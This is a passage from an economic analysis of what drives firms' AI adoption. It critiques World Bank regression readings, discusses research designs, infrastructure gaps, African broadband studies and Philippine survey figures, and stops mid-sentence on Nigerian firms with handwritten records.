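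*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that differences in workers' characteristics and in the mix of firms explain an important share of the gaps in AI adoption between Europe and the United States, and between European countries.

The effect of exposure may also differ between countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares workers in 35 European countries and measures how steeply AI use rises with the exposure of a person's occupation. The slope is steeper in countries where more people use AI (a correlation of 0.89), and much flatter in low-adoption countries such as Romania and Portugal. It also correlates with digital intensity, roughly how much a country relies on digital technology (0.88). This looks like a conditioning effect, in which exposure leads to use mainly where the digital basics are in place. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, because in a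 country where hardly anyone uses AI, use cannot rise much with exposure or any other variable.

### Reading the World Bank's regressions

The World Bank used its firm survey to look for traits that predict AI adoption within the six emerging economies. It tested nine, including management practices, exporting, spending on research, bank loans and workers' use of computers. Each has its own regression, which in simplified form is

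Aᵢ = k + βXᵢ + country + sector + eᵢ

Aᵢ is 1 if firm i uses any AI and 0 if not, Xᵢ is the trait, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the firm's decision. With the country and sector terms, the Bank in effect compares firms in the same country and sector. In a second set of regressions, the outcome is whether a firm is in the top 10 percent for sophistication of AI use.

The Bank writes that a firm with above-median management practices is "17 percent more likely" to adopt AI. This understates the association, because the coefficient for management (β = 0.172) is a difference in percentage points in this kind of model. A little under 30 percent of firms in the six countries use AI. If half the firms are above the median, a gap of 17 points implies adoption rates of roughly 20 percent below it and 38 percent above it. Firms with better management are therefore almost twice as likely to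 use AI.

The Bank's sentence about labour productivity errs in the other direction. It pairs a 1 percent increase in productivity with a 1.2 percent increase in the likelihood of adoption. The coefficient is 0.012, on the logarithm of productivity, so for a firm with twice the productivity the difference is

0.012 × ln 2 ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8 of a percentage point. A 1 percent increase goes with about 0.012 of a point. The Bank's sentence implies about 0.35 of a point (1.2 percent of an adoption rate a little under 30 percent), which is roughly 30 times too much. Even a firm with ten times the productivity of another is less than 3 points more likely to use AI.

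The coefficient is also significant only at the 10 percent level, which means that if there were no relationship, chance would produce one at least this large between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because firms report sales and staff numbers inaccurately, and random errors in these figures pull the coefficient towards zero. Still, the survey gives little reason to think that AI adopters in these countries are much more productive than other firms.

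**Overlapping traits.** Since each regression contains only one trait, its coefficient also picks up the effects of other traits that tend to come with it. Take the version of the invented table in which the effects merely add, and suppose that 400 firms have neither broadband nor good management, 400 have both, and 100 have each one alone. The adoption rates are then

good management: (100 × 10 + 400 × 30) ÷ 500 = 26 percent

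poor management: (400 × 5 + 100 × 25) ÷ 500 = 9 percent

Good management itself accounts for only 5 points of the 17-point gap. The other 12 come from broadband, which 80 percent of well-managed firms have, compared with 20 percent of the rest. These invented numbers deliberately match the Bank's result, to show that a gap that size could appear even if the effect of management were less than a third as large.

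It is unknown whether this happened in the real data, but firm size is an obvious candidate because the regressions leave it out. About 30 percent of firms in the six countries have 20 or more workers, and their rate of chatbot use is 10 points higher than smaller firms'. Even if all of these larger firms had above-median management, they would make up 60 percent of the better-managed half, and size would account for about 6 of the 17 points. This estimate is crude because the group includes firms of 20 workers and firms of 2,000. It suggests that size alone does not explain the gap, but size, computers and exporting together might explain much of it.

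The Bank similarly notes that exporters may have been more productive before they exported. Its chart would not rank causes even without the overlap, because the coefficient for management compares two halves of the sample and the one for productivity is for a 2.7-fold increase. The regressions also include no product of two traits, so they do not estimate d and cannot show whether any two of the nine traits are complements.

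Some of the traits could be results of AI use. A firm that started using a chatbot in 2024 might have launched a new product with its help in 2025. Nayyar and colleagues list both the AI survey and the World Bank's general firm surveys as sources for the chart, so many of the traits probably come from an earlier interview. But the interval could be short. According to the World Bank, the general survey in India ran from April 2025 to April 2026, and interviewers called firms back about AI in March and April 2026. Many firms that use AI will have started before either interview.

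The country terms remove the effect of anything all firms in a country share, such as its laws or the overall state of its power grid. The results can therefore help explain why one Kenyan firm uses AI and another does not, but not why about 40 percent of Kenyan firms use it and only 12 percent of Thai firms do. Management could strongly predict adoption within both countries and still have nothing to do with the gap between them.

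Regressions with more controls reduce some of these problems. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) studies when listed companies first bought OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT, controlling for each company's industry and its earlier revenue, workforce, assets and equipment. Economists often use accumulated spending on sales and administration per employee as a stand-in for organisational know-how. In the study, companies with twice as much of this spending per employee were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year.

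When the sample leaves out technology companies and heavy spenders on research, the estimate halves and is no longer clearly different from zero. The smaller sample gives a less precise estimate, so the drop could be due to chance. It could also mean that the original result partly reflected technology companies' keenness on AI. Any list of controls would miss some traits that matter, such as a chief executive's enthusiasm.

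### Designs that can identify a cause

Researchers can offer a broadband connection or a management course to firms chosen by lottery, then compare their AI use with that of the firms not chosen. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody has measured. It works only for things that researchers can hand out. They cannot randomly turn firms into exporters, but they could offer some firms help with finding foreign buyers. If only half the firms accept an offered connection, the difference between the groups will be about half the effect of the connection itself. The comparison also requires that firms without the offer do not learn from those with it, which is hard to ensure in a small town.

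The World Bank describes a trial in Czechia that combined training, learning from other firms and exposure to a variety of AI tools, and increased adoption by 26 percent. This is good evidence that the package worked there, but because the trial tested the three parts together, it cannot show which of them raised adoption.

To estimate the interaction between broadband and management training, researchers need four groups of firms: broadband only, training only, both and neither. They also need many more firms than they would to estimate an average effect. With 400 firms in each group and adoption around 20 percent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the average effect of training and about 8 for the interaction. Halving the margin for the interaction would take 6,400 firms in total, more than the World Bank interviewed in all seven countries in its survey.

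**Staggered roll-out.** Infrastructure usually reaches some towns years before others, and researchers can treat the towns still waiting as a comparison group. Suppose that AI adoption rises from 10 to 22 percent in towns that get a fibre-optic cable and from 8 to 13 percent in towns that do not (these figures are invented too). The estimated effect is

(22 − 10) − (13 − 8) = 7 points

Subtracting the change in AI use among firms in towns without a cable connection from the change among firms in newly connected towns removes both the national rise in AI use and any permanent difference between the towns. Researchers need the date each town was connected and data on firms before and after. They also have to assume that adoption would have risen equally in both groups without the cable. The assumption fails if the telephone company first connected the towns that were about to boom.

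To judge whether an internet cable caused adoption, researchers normally check that firms with and without access to it were on similar trends before it arrived. AI offers hardly any earlier trend to compare for a cable laid around 2022, because even in Kenya and Nigeria, where adoption is now high, fewer than 5 percent of firms had started using AI by then. Trends in older technologies, such as websites or accounting software, would be a reasonable substitute.

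Researchers can also use a roll-out to look for a conditioning effect if firms' management was scored before the cable arrived. They can then estimate the effect of the connection on AI adoption separately for well-managed and poorly managed firms. Scores taken afterwards would be less useful, since a fast connection might itself change how managers work.

**Panels.** A panel follows the same firms over time, which lets researchers compare each firm with its own past:

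Aᵢₜ = fᵢ + gₜ + βXᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here t is the year, fᵢ stands for everything permanent about firm i, and gₜ stands for changes that affect all firms, such as the launch of a better chatbot. Only firms whose trait changes contribute to the estimate of β. This makes the effect of management hard to estimate, because management tends to change slowly. A panel also doesn't separate the effects of things that change together. A new managing director might bring in both monthly targets and an AI subscription, and it would look as though the targets had led to the subscription.

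Some of the data already exist. The World Bank tries to re-interview at least half the firms from its previous survey whenever it returns to a country, and its *Data Updates* (2026) announced 13 new panel datasets in October. Researchers can also link the Indian AI answers to each firm's earlier interview. To follow changes in AI use with this method, interviewers would have to ask the same firms the same AI questions at least twice, in identical words, because small changes in wording can greatly affect the answers. Castellacci cites a finding that 7 percent of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17 percent said they used it in any business function.

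When economists have no panel of firms, they sometimes follow whole industries. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, relate AI adoption to perceived obstacles and other possible drivers in 24 industries across 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Economists can use such data to check whether adoption rose faster in industries where an obstacle eased, but not whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that had faced the obstacle.

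## Electricity, broadband and devices

Every AI tool needs electricity and a device, and nearly all need an internet connection at least some of the time, so poor infrastructure is an obvious possible reason why firms don't adopt AI. Internet access varies in quality, though, and a connection that is good enough for a chatbot may be useless for a factory's inspection cameras.

### What different tools need

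A firm has coverage if a network reaches its address, and a connection if it subscribes to that network. Many firms have coverage but no connection, because the service costs too much or the owner sees no use for it. The owner or a clerk may still use a chatbot on a personal phone, but accounting software with built-in AI and automated workflows usually need a connection at the firm's own computers. A firm that no network reaches can run only AI models that fit on a phone or computer.

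A connection's speed is the amount of data it carries per second, measured in megabits (8 megabits make a megabyte). A typed question works on almost any connection. If the imaginary grocer's photograph of a price list is 3 megabytes, it takes about a second to send at 25 megabits per second, and only 12 seconds at 2. If the container factory sent a contractor 20 gigabytes of lid photographs to train an inspection model, the transfer would take nearly two hours at 25 megabits per second and nine minutes at 300. Two hours would be acceptable because the factory would rarely need to send so much. But ten cameras that each send video to a distant data centre at 4 megabits per second need 40 megabits per second all day. With a slower line, the factory would have to run the model on a computer in the building.

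Reliability is the share of working hours in which the power and the connection both work. The grocer can wait out a power cut with a charged phone, provided the nearest mobile mast has a battery or generator. An agent that reorders her stock would depend on more things at once. Suppose the shop's power, its internet connection and the wholesaler's ordering system each work 95 percent of the time and fail independently. The share of the time that all three work is

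0.95³ ≈ 0.86

or 86 percent. The true share would probably be a little higher, because a single power cut often takes out the shop and the local network together.

When the power fails, the factory's moulding machines stop along with the cameras, so there are no lids to inspect. Power cuts disrupt inspection only if a generator keeps the machines running while the internet is down, and running the model on a local computer avoids this.

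Firms need both a device and data, and how affordable these are depends on the firm's revenue. A monthly plan of 5 gigabytes would be enough to send more than 1,600 of the grocer's photographs, but one of the factory's cameras would use it up in under three hours.

### The gaps between countries

The World Bank's 2026 report gives the following figures, mostly for 2023 and 2024:

| Measure | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
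|---|---|---|
| People with access to electricity | under half | nearly all |
| People who use the internet | about a quarter | 93% |
| Adults who own a mobile phone | 63% | 95% |
| Internet speed (megabits per second) | under 25 | over 300 |
| Fixed broadband plan with 5 gigabytes, as a share of average monthly income | 29% | about 1% |
| Typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | about 60% | about 4% |

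About half of people in lower-middle-income countries, which include India, Kenya and Nigeria, use the internet, but speeds in these countries are below 25 megabits per second.

About half of firms in Latin America and the Caribbean and in South Asia report power outages, compared with about three quarters in Sub-Saharan Africa. These shares are a crude measure of reliability because they don't reflect how often outages happen or whether a firm has a generator that keeps it running.

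The price figures compare the cost of broadband with one person's income, so they describe the grocer's position much better than the factory's. If average income is $70 a month, a broadband plan at 29 percent of it costs about $20. That would be a significant expense for a shop with three workers but a negligible one for a factory with 80. The factory is more likely to have trouble because no provider sells a fast, dependable line on its industrial estate at a price it would consider.

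Most of the table also describes people, including farmers and children, rather than firms. Formal firms are mostly in towns, where networks are better. Most firms in the World Bank's AI survey already use messaging apps and office software, so lack of any internet connection cannot be the main reason so many of them don't use AI. It could easily be the main reason a village shop in a low-income country doesn't use AI.

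### How broadband could raise AI adoption

The argument that better broadband leads more firms to adopt AI has four premises:

1. A new network brings a usable and affordable service to firms that did not have one.
2. Those firms subscribe to it.
3. The connection makes an AI tool possible for them, or worth more.
4. Nothing else stops them from adopting it.

Some firms drop out at each step between gaining access to broadband and adopting AI. Suppose a cable reaches a town with 100 firms that have no broadband. Sixty subscribe, and 40 of these can now run an AI tool that they couldn't run before. If only 10 of the 40 know about the tool, can afford it and have the records it needs, the cable raises adoption by 10 percentage points. If a lower price persuaded all 100 firms to subscribe, the same proportions would give about 17 points. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because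 the last firms to subscribe tend to have the least use for a connection.

The third premise is weak for chatbots, because a mobile signal is enough for them. It is much stronger for tools that move a lot of data or have to be online all day. The fourth premise fails for any firm with a second barrier, such as paper records.

Broadband could also raise AI adoption more slowly. A firm that gets a good connection might first move its accounts online, then take orders through a website, and find several years later that adding AI is cheap. Researchers who measure AI use a year after the cable arrives would miss this effect.

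### Submarine cables in Africa

*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) is the best-known study of fast internet and firms in poorer countries. Between 2009 and 2012, companies landed ten undersea cables in Africa, which had until then relied on older cables and satellite links. The new cables sped up the internet much more in places near a national fibre-optic network than in places far from one. Large engineering projects run late for many reasons, so the year a cable arrived probably had little to do with how local businesses were doing.

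Hjort and Poulsen compared the change in places near the fibre with the change in places a little further off. In simplified form,

Yᵢₜ = β(Nearᵢ × Afterₜ) + location + country and period + eᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is an outcome, such as whether a person in place i has a job at time t. Nearᵢ is 1 if the place is within about 560 metres of a fibre line and 0 if it is further away, up to about 11 kilometres. Afterₜ is 1 once the country has its undersea cable. β is the effect of fast internet, the same kind of estimate as in a staggered roll-out.

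Hjort and Poulsen used three sets of surveys covering 12 countries to estimate how fast internet affected employment. It raised the probability of having a job by an estimated 4.6, 7.7 and 2.2 percentage points in the three sets, and most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations. In the countries that had data on firms, they also found signs of more new firms, higher productivity and more exporting.

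Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of the results from the published files. This checked the calculations but not the choices behind them. When Roodman (2024) changed some of those choices in a comment on the original paper, most of the effects shrank.

Roodman objects mainly to the 560-metre cutoff. Most Africans with broadband connect wirelessly. In 2012 the continent had 51 million wireless subscriptions and 2 million wired ones, and a mobile mast serves people well beyond 560 metres. Some places close to a fibre line also cannot connect to it, because the line only passes through on its way to a city. Many of the surveys do not record locations precisely enough to tell 500 metres from two kilometres.

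Roodman used an early map of 3G mobile coverage, from 2014, to check which places had broadband. In one of the surveys, the places that Hjort and Poulsen had classed as near the fibre were less likely to have 3G than the places in the comparison group. Roodman then moved the boundary between the two groups out to about 11 kilometres from the fibre, moved the outer limit of the comparison group to about 22, and used better coordinates for that survey. With these changes, the places near the fibre were much more likely to have 3G than those in the comparison group.

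The average effect on employment across the three sources was originally 3.6 points (standard error 1.2). Correcting the data and locations reduced it to 2.6, and using the wider zones reduced it further, to 0.4 or 0.5 (standard error 0.7). At 0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 1.8 points, so a modest gain in employment is still possible, but a gain of 3.6 points is unlikely.

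The results for firms are less reliable. Hjort and Poulsen used the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys for six countries (Ghana, Kenya, Mauritania, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania) and classed a whole town as connected if the fibre network passed through it. Roodman found that the estimates depend entirely on the Nigerian data, which identify only the state each firm is in, an area far too large to show whether the firm is near a cable. A separate result for Ethiopian manufacturers held when Roodman located their towns again, but not when he used the wider zones.

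The 3G map shows where people had mobile internet better than it shows where firms had a wired line. If the gains came mainly from wired offices, wider zones would combine those offices with places that had no wire, making a real effect look smaller. Roodman points out that copper phone wires can carry broadband much further than 500 metres, which weakens this defence of the study but does not rule it out. On balance, the study no longer gives strong evidence that fast internet changed African firms. It also concerns the technologies of around 2010, such as email, websites and online ordering, and measures jobs, productivity and trade rather than the adoption of any particular tool.

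### Studies closer to AI

Under its Broadband China programme, the Chinese government chose groups of demonstration cities for faster network construction. *Digital infrastructure construction and the development of new-quality productive forces in enterprises* compares firms in these cities with firms elsewhere, using data on companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2011 to 2023. It finds that the programme raised "new-type productivity", its term for growth that comes from advanced technology, partly by speeding up the companies' "smart transformation". The effect was larger for private companies, growing companies and those in major cities.

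The design is a reasonable one, but several things limit what it can show about AI:

- The government may have picked cities whose technology industries were about to grow anyway.
- Cities joined at different times, and simple versions of the method use the early cities as a comparison for the later ones. If the benefits of broadband build up over years, the early cities are still improving because of their own broadband, which distorts the estimate.
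- Finding that the programme raised both smart transformation and productivity does not establish that one caused the other.
- Listed companies are large, and nearly all of them were surely online before the programme. The results are about a better connection for a big company, not a first connection for a small one.

"Smart transformation" also differs from using AI. Researchers often measure the digitalisation of Chinese listed companies by counting terms such as "artificial intelligence" in their annual reports. A company in a demonstration city has good reason to use these terms whether or not it has changed how it works.

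A second problem is that cities often joined several programmes. *Research on the Impact of the "Broadband China" Strategy and Smart City* (Han, Li and Xu, 2026) examines Broadband China together with the smart-city pilots, a separate scheme for using digital technology to run cities. The study uses double machine learning, in which algorithms work out how to adjust for many measured differences between cities. Its outcome is the "digital intelligence" of a whole city, which is an even less direct measure of how many firms use AI.

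*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) measures the effect of remote work, rather than broadband, on firms' investment in generative AI. The idea is that companies whose staff work from home have to buy remote access, security and shared data systems, which they can reuse when they introduce AI. Chatbots can often help with jobs that people can do from home, so simply comparing firms with more and less remote work would be misleading. The paper therefore uses instruments, which are factors that push some firms towards remote work but should have no other influence on their AI investment. It also controls for permanent differences between firms and between occupations.

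More remote work led to more investment in generative AI. In communications with investors, companies connected remote work with spending on data systems, cloud access and security, and they mentioned the same things when they discussed AI. This supports the slower route from broadband to AI, in which one digital investment makes the next one cheaper. The finding has limited relevance to a factory in Kenya. The paper controls for differences between American metropolitan areas, and companies that hold discussions with investors are mostly large. It also doesn't compare firms that have an internet connection with firms that don't.

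None of these studies compares firms' AI use before and after an internet cable reached them, and none measures power cuts. Researchers could begin to study power cuts by linking Indian firms' answers about AI to their earlier answers about outages in the World Bank's general survey. Comparing neighbouring firms with different numbers of outages would show whether outages and AI use are correlated. It would not prove that outages affect AI use, since better-run firms may have chosen sites with more reliable power.

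### The Philippines

The Philippines is a useful test because most of its businesses are online. According to the Philippine Statistics Authority, 90.8 percent of the country's 281,153 business establishments had computers in 2021 and 81 percent had internet access. An establishment is a single place of business, so a firm with three branches counts as three.

AI use was much lower, though published accounts differ on how low. The Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a government research institute, issued a statement about a paper by Quimba, Moreno and Salazar. The statement, *PH businesses lag in AI adoption despite digital access*, reports that 14.9 percent of firms use AI tools, then gives overall adoption as 3 percent without explaining the difference.

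The 14.9 percent figure comes from the institute's survey of innovation, which Albert, Quimba and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Extent of Innovation in Philippine Business and Industry*. The survey covered 10,489 establishments and had a response rate of 91.2 percent. Only 20.7 percent of firms said they were aware of the technologies of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label for AI, robotics, 3D printing and similar tools. Firms also reported which of 15 such technologies they used.

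The two figures fit together if only the firms that were aware of the technologies answered the second question. In that case 14.9 percent is a share of the aware firms, and the share of all firms is

0.207 × 0.149 ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percent. The AI paper's exact figure, as quoted by CoinGeek, is 3.02 percent. The same multiplication works for other groups:

| Group | Aware of the technologies (%) | Use AI, in the innovation survey (%) | Product of the two (%) | Overall AI adoption, as PIDS reports it (%) |
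|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 20.7 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 3.02 |
| Large firms | 31.4 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 5.29 |
| Business process outsourcing | 28.0 | 26.2 | 7.3 | 7.19 |
| Information and communications technology | 31.3 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 5.94 |
| Agriculture | 13.5 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 1.55 |

This is an inference, because Albert and colleagues do not say which firms the 14.9 percent covers, but five matches this close are unlikely to be a coincidence. The right figure for all Philippine firms is very probably about 3 percent.

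If every AI user was online, about 4 percent of online businesses used AI (3.02 ÷ 81). Even if the correct figure for all firms were 14.9 percent, the share would be about 18 percent. At least in 2021, having an internet connection was far from enough to lead most firms to use AI.

The 3 percent figure may be somewhat too low, because a manager who had never heard of the Fourth Industrial Revolution would count as a non-user even if the firm's bookkeeping software contained AI. Other reported figures may be too high. About half of the firms reported using the Internet of Things (sensors and other devices that send data over the internet), but Albert and colleagues suspect that many confused it with the internet itself.

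Many of these businesses were online in a limited sense. Only 21.7 percent had a website, and 38.1 percent of employees routinely used an internet-connected computer at work. A firm with one connected laptop counts as online, but most of its staff couldn't have used an AI tool at their desks.

PIDS lists weak digital infrastructure among the barriers to AI. The innovation survey can't confirm this, because its list of barriers doesn't include poor internet or electricity. The options included the high cost of the technology, which 47.5 percent of firms chose, and a lack of funds, trained staff, information or need. Some of the infrastructure evidence that CoinGeek quotes comes from an international index on which the Philippines scores zero for supercomputers, which matter for training large models but not for using a chatbot in a shop.

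The regional figures are also hard to interpret. Metro Manila has the highest, at 25.4 percent, but this appears to be its share of all the firms that use AI rather than the percentage of its own firms that use it. Metro Manila would have a large share even if firms everywhere were equally likely to use AI, because so many businesses are there.

All of these data are from 2021, before ChatGPT, when a firm that wanted AI usually had to buy specialised software. In June 2026 the president of the Management Association of the Philippines said that 86 percent of Filipino professionals used AI at work but only about 15 percent of companies had formally adopted it, according to SunStar's *Workers embrace AI faster than firms, exposing gaps* (2026). The 15 percent may well be the 2021 figure repeated. If the 86 percent is roughly right, many employees now use chatbots over connections that their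 employers already had. Professionals are among the best-connected people in the country, though, so their use of AI is weak evidence about businesses such as a rice mill in Mindanao.

### Satellites, shared networks and cheaper phones

Governments can improve coverage without laying a cable to every town. Satellite internet reaches places that fixed and mobile networks do not, and Bangladesh, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda have opened their markets to providers such as Starlink, according to the World Bank. A satellite dish can connect a remote factory, but it still needs electricity and doesn't make data cheap for a grocer.

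Sharing infrastructure mainly lowers cost. Suppose a fibre line to a town costs $1 million and the town has 2,000 potential subscribers. If two companies each build a line, together they have to recover $1,000 per subscriber, compared with $500 if they share one. The saving could make it worthwhile to serve a town that neither company would have served alone. But whoever controls the shared line could overcharge the other company or keep it out, so the World Bank recommends sharing with careful oversight, and mainly where private investment alone cannot provide service at a reasonable cost.

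Cheaper devices help the smallest businesses most. The World Bank reports that handset purchases in Kenya rose by more than 200 percent after the government removed a 16 percent value added tax on them. Removing the tax could lower the price by at most 14 percent (16 ÷ 116). A price cut that small would rarely triple sales, so other changes in a fast-growing phone market probably account for much of the increase. Shops and phone companies also let buyers spread the cost over time through pay-as-you-go plans, which matters when a smartphone costs more than half a month's income. The World Bank cites an estimate that access to such financing is worth as much to the average user as a 3.4 to 6 percent rise in annual income.

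### Is connectivity necessary or sufficient?

A condition is necessary for adopting AI if no firm adopts without it. It is sufficient if every firm that has it adopts.

Almost all chatbot use requires an internet connection, the main exception being small models that run on the phone itself. Fixed broadband is not necessary. Some Nigerian firms with handwritten records use chatbots on mobile phones, in a region where three quarters of firms report power outages. A good connection is also not enough to ensure adoption. Almost all American firms can get one, but only 34 percent use a chatbot. Thai firms generally have steadier power and faster internet than Nigerian firms, yet 12 percent of them use AI of any kind, compared with about 40 percent in Nigeria. Other differences between the two countries could hide some benefit from Thailand's better networks, but they would have to be very large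 for connectivity to be the main reason some formal firms adopt AI and others do not.

Deeper use of AI depends more on infrastructure. A dependable connection is nearly essential for agents and automated workflows, which normally run in distant data centres and exchange data with other systems all day. A firm can make up for poor public networks by paying for a generator, batteries, a second internet provider or a satellite dish, which the container factory could afford but the grocer could not. An inspection camera whose model runs on a local computer needs steady power but only occasional internet access.

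Connectivity is not enough for deeper use of AI either. Among American firms with 20 or more workers, 58 percent use neither agents nor process automation, though almost all of them must have broadband. In the six emerging economies, 86 percent of firms that size use neither. Slow or unreliable connections might explain part of the difference, but no study has measured how much. New networks are likely to add the most AI users in low-income countries and among very small businesses, where many people still have no connection. Most of these new users would probably start with a chatbot.

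## Digital records, software and cloud services

A firm with steady power and a fast connection can reach almost any AI tool, but many are of little use unless the firm has data to put into them. Data infrastructure is the digital records, software, cloud services and outside data sources that AI tools draw on. A firm owns some of it, rents some, and relies on other people for the rest.

### What a firm owns, rents and gets from others

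A firm's most basic digital asset is a record of what it sells, buys, stocks and is owed, which it can keep in a spreadsheet. Larger firms often use customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores each customer's orders and complaints, and enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which links accounts, purchasing, stock and production. The imaginary grocer's notebook contains many of the same facts as a small sales system, but she would have to type them in or photograph them before software could use them.

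Cloud computing lets firms rent storage and processing power, a platform for building their own programs, or finished software such as an online accounts package. *Exploring the Drivers and Performance Impacts of Advanced Digital Technologies* (Gutiérrez, Gallego and Herrera, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in defining it as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can start and stop using quickly.

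Renting makes occasional heavy computing affordable. Suppose the container factory needs a powerful computer for 20 hours to train its inspection model. Renting one at $3 an hour would cost $60, while buying one would cost $8,000. Renting stays cheaper until the factory has used about 2,700 hours. However, firms that rent have to keep paying, often to a foreign supplier, and they need a reliable internet connection to use the service.

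Banks, phone companies, governments and the public own other useful data, including payment records, weather data, market prices, and text and speech in local languages. In Kenya, according to the World Bank, the mobile-money service M-PESA used AI to score people's creditworthiness from their payments and purchases of phone credit, targeting 18 million users without bank accounts. A grocer who takes mobile payments could get a loan this way without using any AI herself. If her customers pay in cash, the lender has much less data for assessing her credit. The Bank warns that such scoring could entrench exclusion if the data leave out women, informal workers and small businesses.

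### Why a sales forecast needs years of records and a chatbot needs none

Suppose the container factory wants to forecast how many food tubs supermarkets will order next December. A simple model is

sales = base level × growth × seasonal factor × chance

The software has to estimate the first three from past sales.

A second year of records helps a firm tell growth from seasonal demand. In the factory's first year of records, monthly sales rise from 100,000 tubs in January to 150,000 in December. The business may have grown by half, or supermarkets may just buy more tubs for the holidays. If sales fall back to 110,000 the next January, the factory has grown by about 10 percent in a year and most of the December rise was seasonal. If they stay at 150,000, most of the rise was growth.

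**Averaging out chance.** A single December can be misleading, perhaps because one supermarket ran a promotion. If chance typically moves a month's sales by 20 percent, the error in a seasonal factor estimated from n Decembers is roughly

20 ÷ √n percent

This is 20 percent with one December, 14 percent with two and 10 percent with four. Some seasons also move. Eid, for example, comes about 11 days earlier each year, so the software needs the festival's dates as well as the month.

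To test the forecast, the factory should hold back its latest year of sales and check how well the model predicts them. Four years of records therefore leave only three for training.

Sales records understate demand when a product runs out. If a grocer stocks 40 bags of rice and sells the last one on the 20th of a 30-day month, her records show 40 sales, although customers would probably have bought about 60. A model trained on that figure will forecast 40 again, and she will run out again. To correct for this, she needs to know the day the rice ran out. Sales that nobody entered during a power cut also look like low demand, and a product that is renamed in the system loses its sales history.

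Retailers have had the same difficulty with AI that recommends products. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* that retailers could install tills and stock systems quickly, but recommendation models needed years of data and repeated refinement.

The years of data can come from more than one firm. A supplier that has trained a forecasting model on thousands of shops can learn the usual seasonal pattern from them, and might need only a few months of the grocer's own sales to judge how busy her shop is. But if few shops in her country have digital tills, the supplier has little local data to train on either.

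A chatbot can work without a firm's sales records because its developer has already trained it on a large amount of text, and the user supplies any other information in the request. If the grocer asks how much rice to order for December, the chatbot can offer only general advice until she gives it some figures. She could photograph her notebook, ask the chatbot to put the entries in a table, and then check the table for misread numbers. In this way, a chatbot can help a firm create the digital records it lacks.

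### Do firms have to climb a ladder to AI?

Many researchers describe digital technologies as a ladder, in which firms start with websites and business software, move on to cloud computing, and reach AI last. This could mean that firms with the earlier technologies are more likely to use AI, that firms usually adopt the technologies in this order, or that firms cannot use AI without the earlier ones. The evidence that firms with the earlier technologies are more likely to use AI is strong, while the evidence about the order is weaker. At least for chatbots, firms do not need the earlier technologies.

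Gutiérrez and colleagues studied firms in Chile, Colombia and Ecuador, using surveys by the national statistical offices. Only the Colombian survey, in 2019 and 2020, asked about AI. About 14 percent of service firms used it, compared with less than half that share in manufacturing and in retail and wholesale. After controlling for traits such as size, age, staff training and broadband speed, the study found that Colombian firms that used cloud computing were more likely to use AI, by 5 percentage points in manufacturing and 7 in the other two sectors, which are large differences given how few firms used AI.

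AI use was also strongly associated with business software. The study combines several kinds of software, including CRM and ERP, into an index. If the index runs from 0 (none of them) to 1 (all of them), firms with all of them were 30 to 35 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms with none.

These results don't establish that firms moved from one technology to the next. The survey covered many of the same firms in both years, so researchers could check whether firms with cloud computing but no AI in 2019 were especially likely to have AI in 2020, but the published regressions don't include this check. Two of the supposed steps, business software and cloud computing, also overlap, as Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge, because firms rent much of their business software through the cloud. The measure of cloud use is also rough, because the Colombian questionnaire listed cloud computing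 among "methodologies or certifications adopted by the firm", and managers whose firms used online accounting software may not have reported it there.

The study provides less clear evidence on whether AI increases sales. Among firms with similar staff and inputs, AI users had sales about 6 percent higher in manufacturing, 2 percent higher in retail and wholesale, and 14 percent higher in services. After an adjustment meant to account for successful firms being more likely to adopt AI, only the difference in services remained clearly above zero. That result is also uncertain, because the estimate is only about twice its standard error and the study's abstract describes the effect of AI as no longer significant.

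The OECD has evidence from 15 high-income countries for 2017 to 2023. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, counted how many firms used each pair of technologies, then measured how central each technology was in the resulting network. In their measure, a technology scores highly if firms often use it alongside others that also score highly:

cᵢ = (1 ÷ λ) × Σ nᵢⱼcⱼ

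Here cᵢ is the centrality of technology i, nᵢⱼ is the number of firms that use both i and j, and λ is a scaling constant. Cloud computing, CRM, ERP and fast broadband were the most central. The paper concludes that advanced technologies such as AI "tend to build on enabling ones".

Centrality is weak evidence for this, because a common technology will often be used alongside others even when they are unrelated. If 700 of 1,000 firms used the cloud, 100 used robots and 50 used AI, with no connection between the three, then on average 35 firms would use both AI and the cloud, and 5 would use both AI and robots. The cloud would look seven times as closely linked to AI only because more firms use it.

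The paper's regressions avoid this problem by comparing firms of similar size and age in the same industry. In all nine countries with suitable data, firms that used a larger share of the other digital technologies were more likely to use AI. But most of the surveys drew a new sample each time, so they show which technologies firms use together rather than which came first. A firm might also start using AI without deciding to, if its CRM supplier adds an AI feature in a routine update.

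The World Bank cites better evidence on whether firms adopt other digital technologies before AI. Firms that already used technologies such as cloud computing before the recent surge in AI went on to adopt generative AI at much higher rates than other firms. But the earlier technologies may not have led to AI adoption, because a manager who is keen on technology might have adopted both anyway.

#### Nigerian firms with handwritten records

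In the World Bank's survey of 777 Nigerian firms, 21 percent of those with mainly handwritten records use AI, which shows that a firm can adopt AI without computerising its records first. Even if only 100 of the surveyed firms kept such records, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the true share would still be well above zero. However, some of these firms may also have a computer or a few spreadsheets, since their records are only mainly handwritten.

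The same figure supports the milder claim that firms with digital records use AI more. About 40 percent of all Nigerian firms use AI, roughly twice the rate among those with handwritten records. If 30 percent of firms wrote their records by hand, the rate among the rest would have to be

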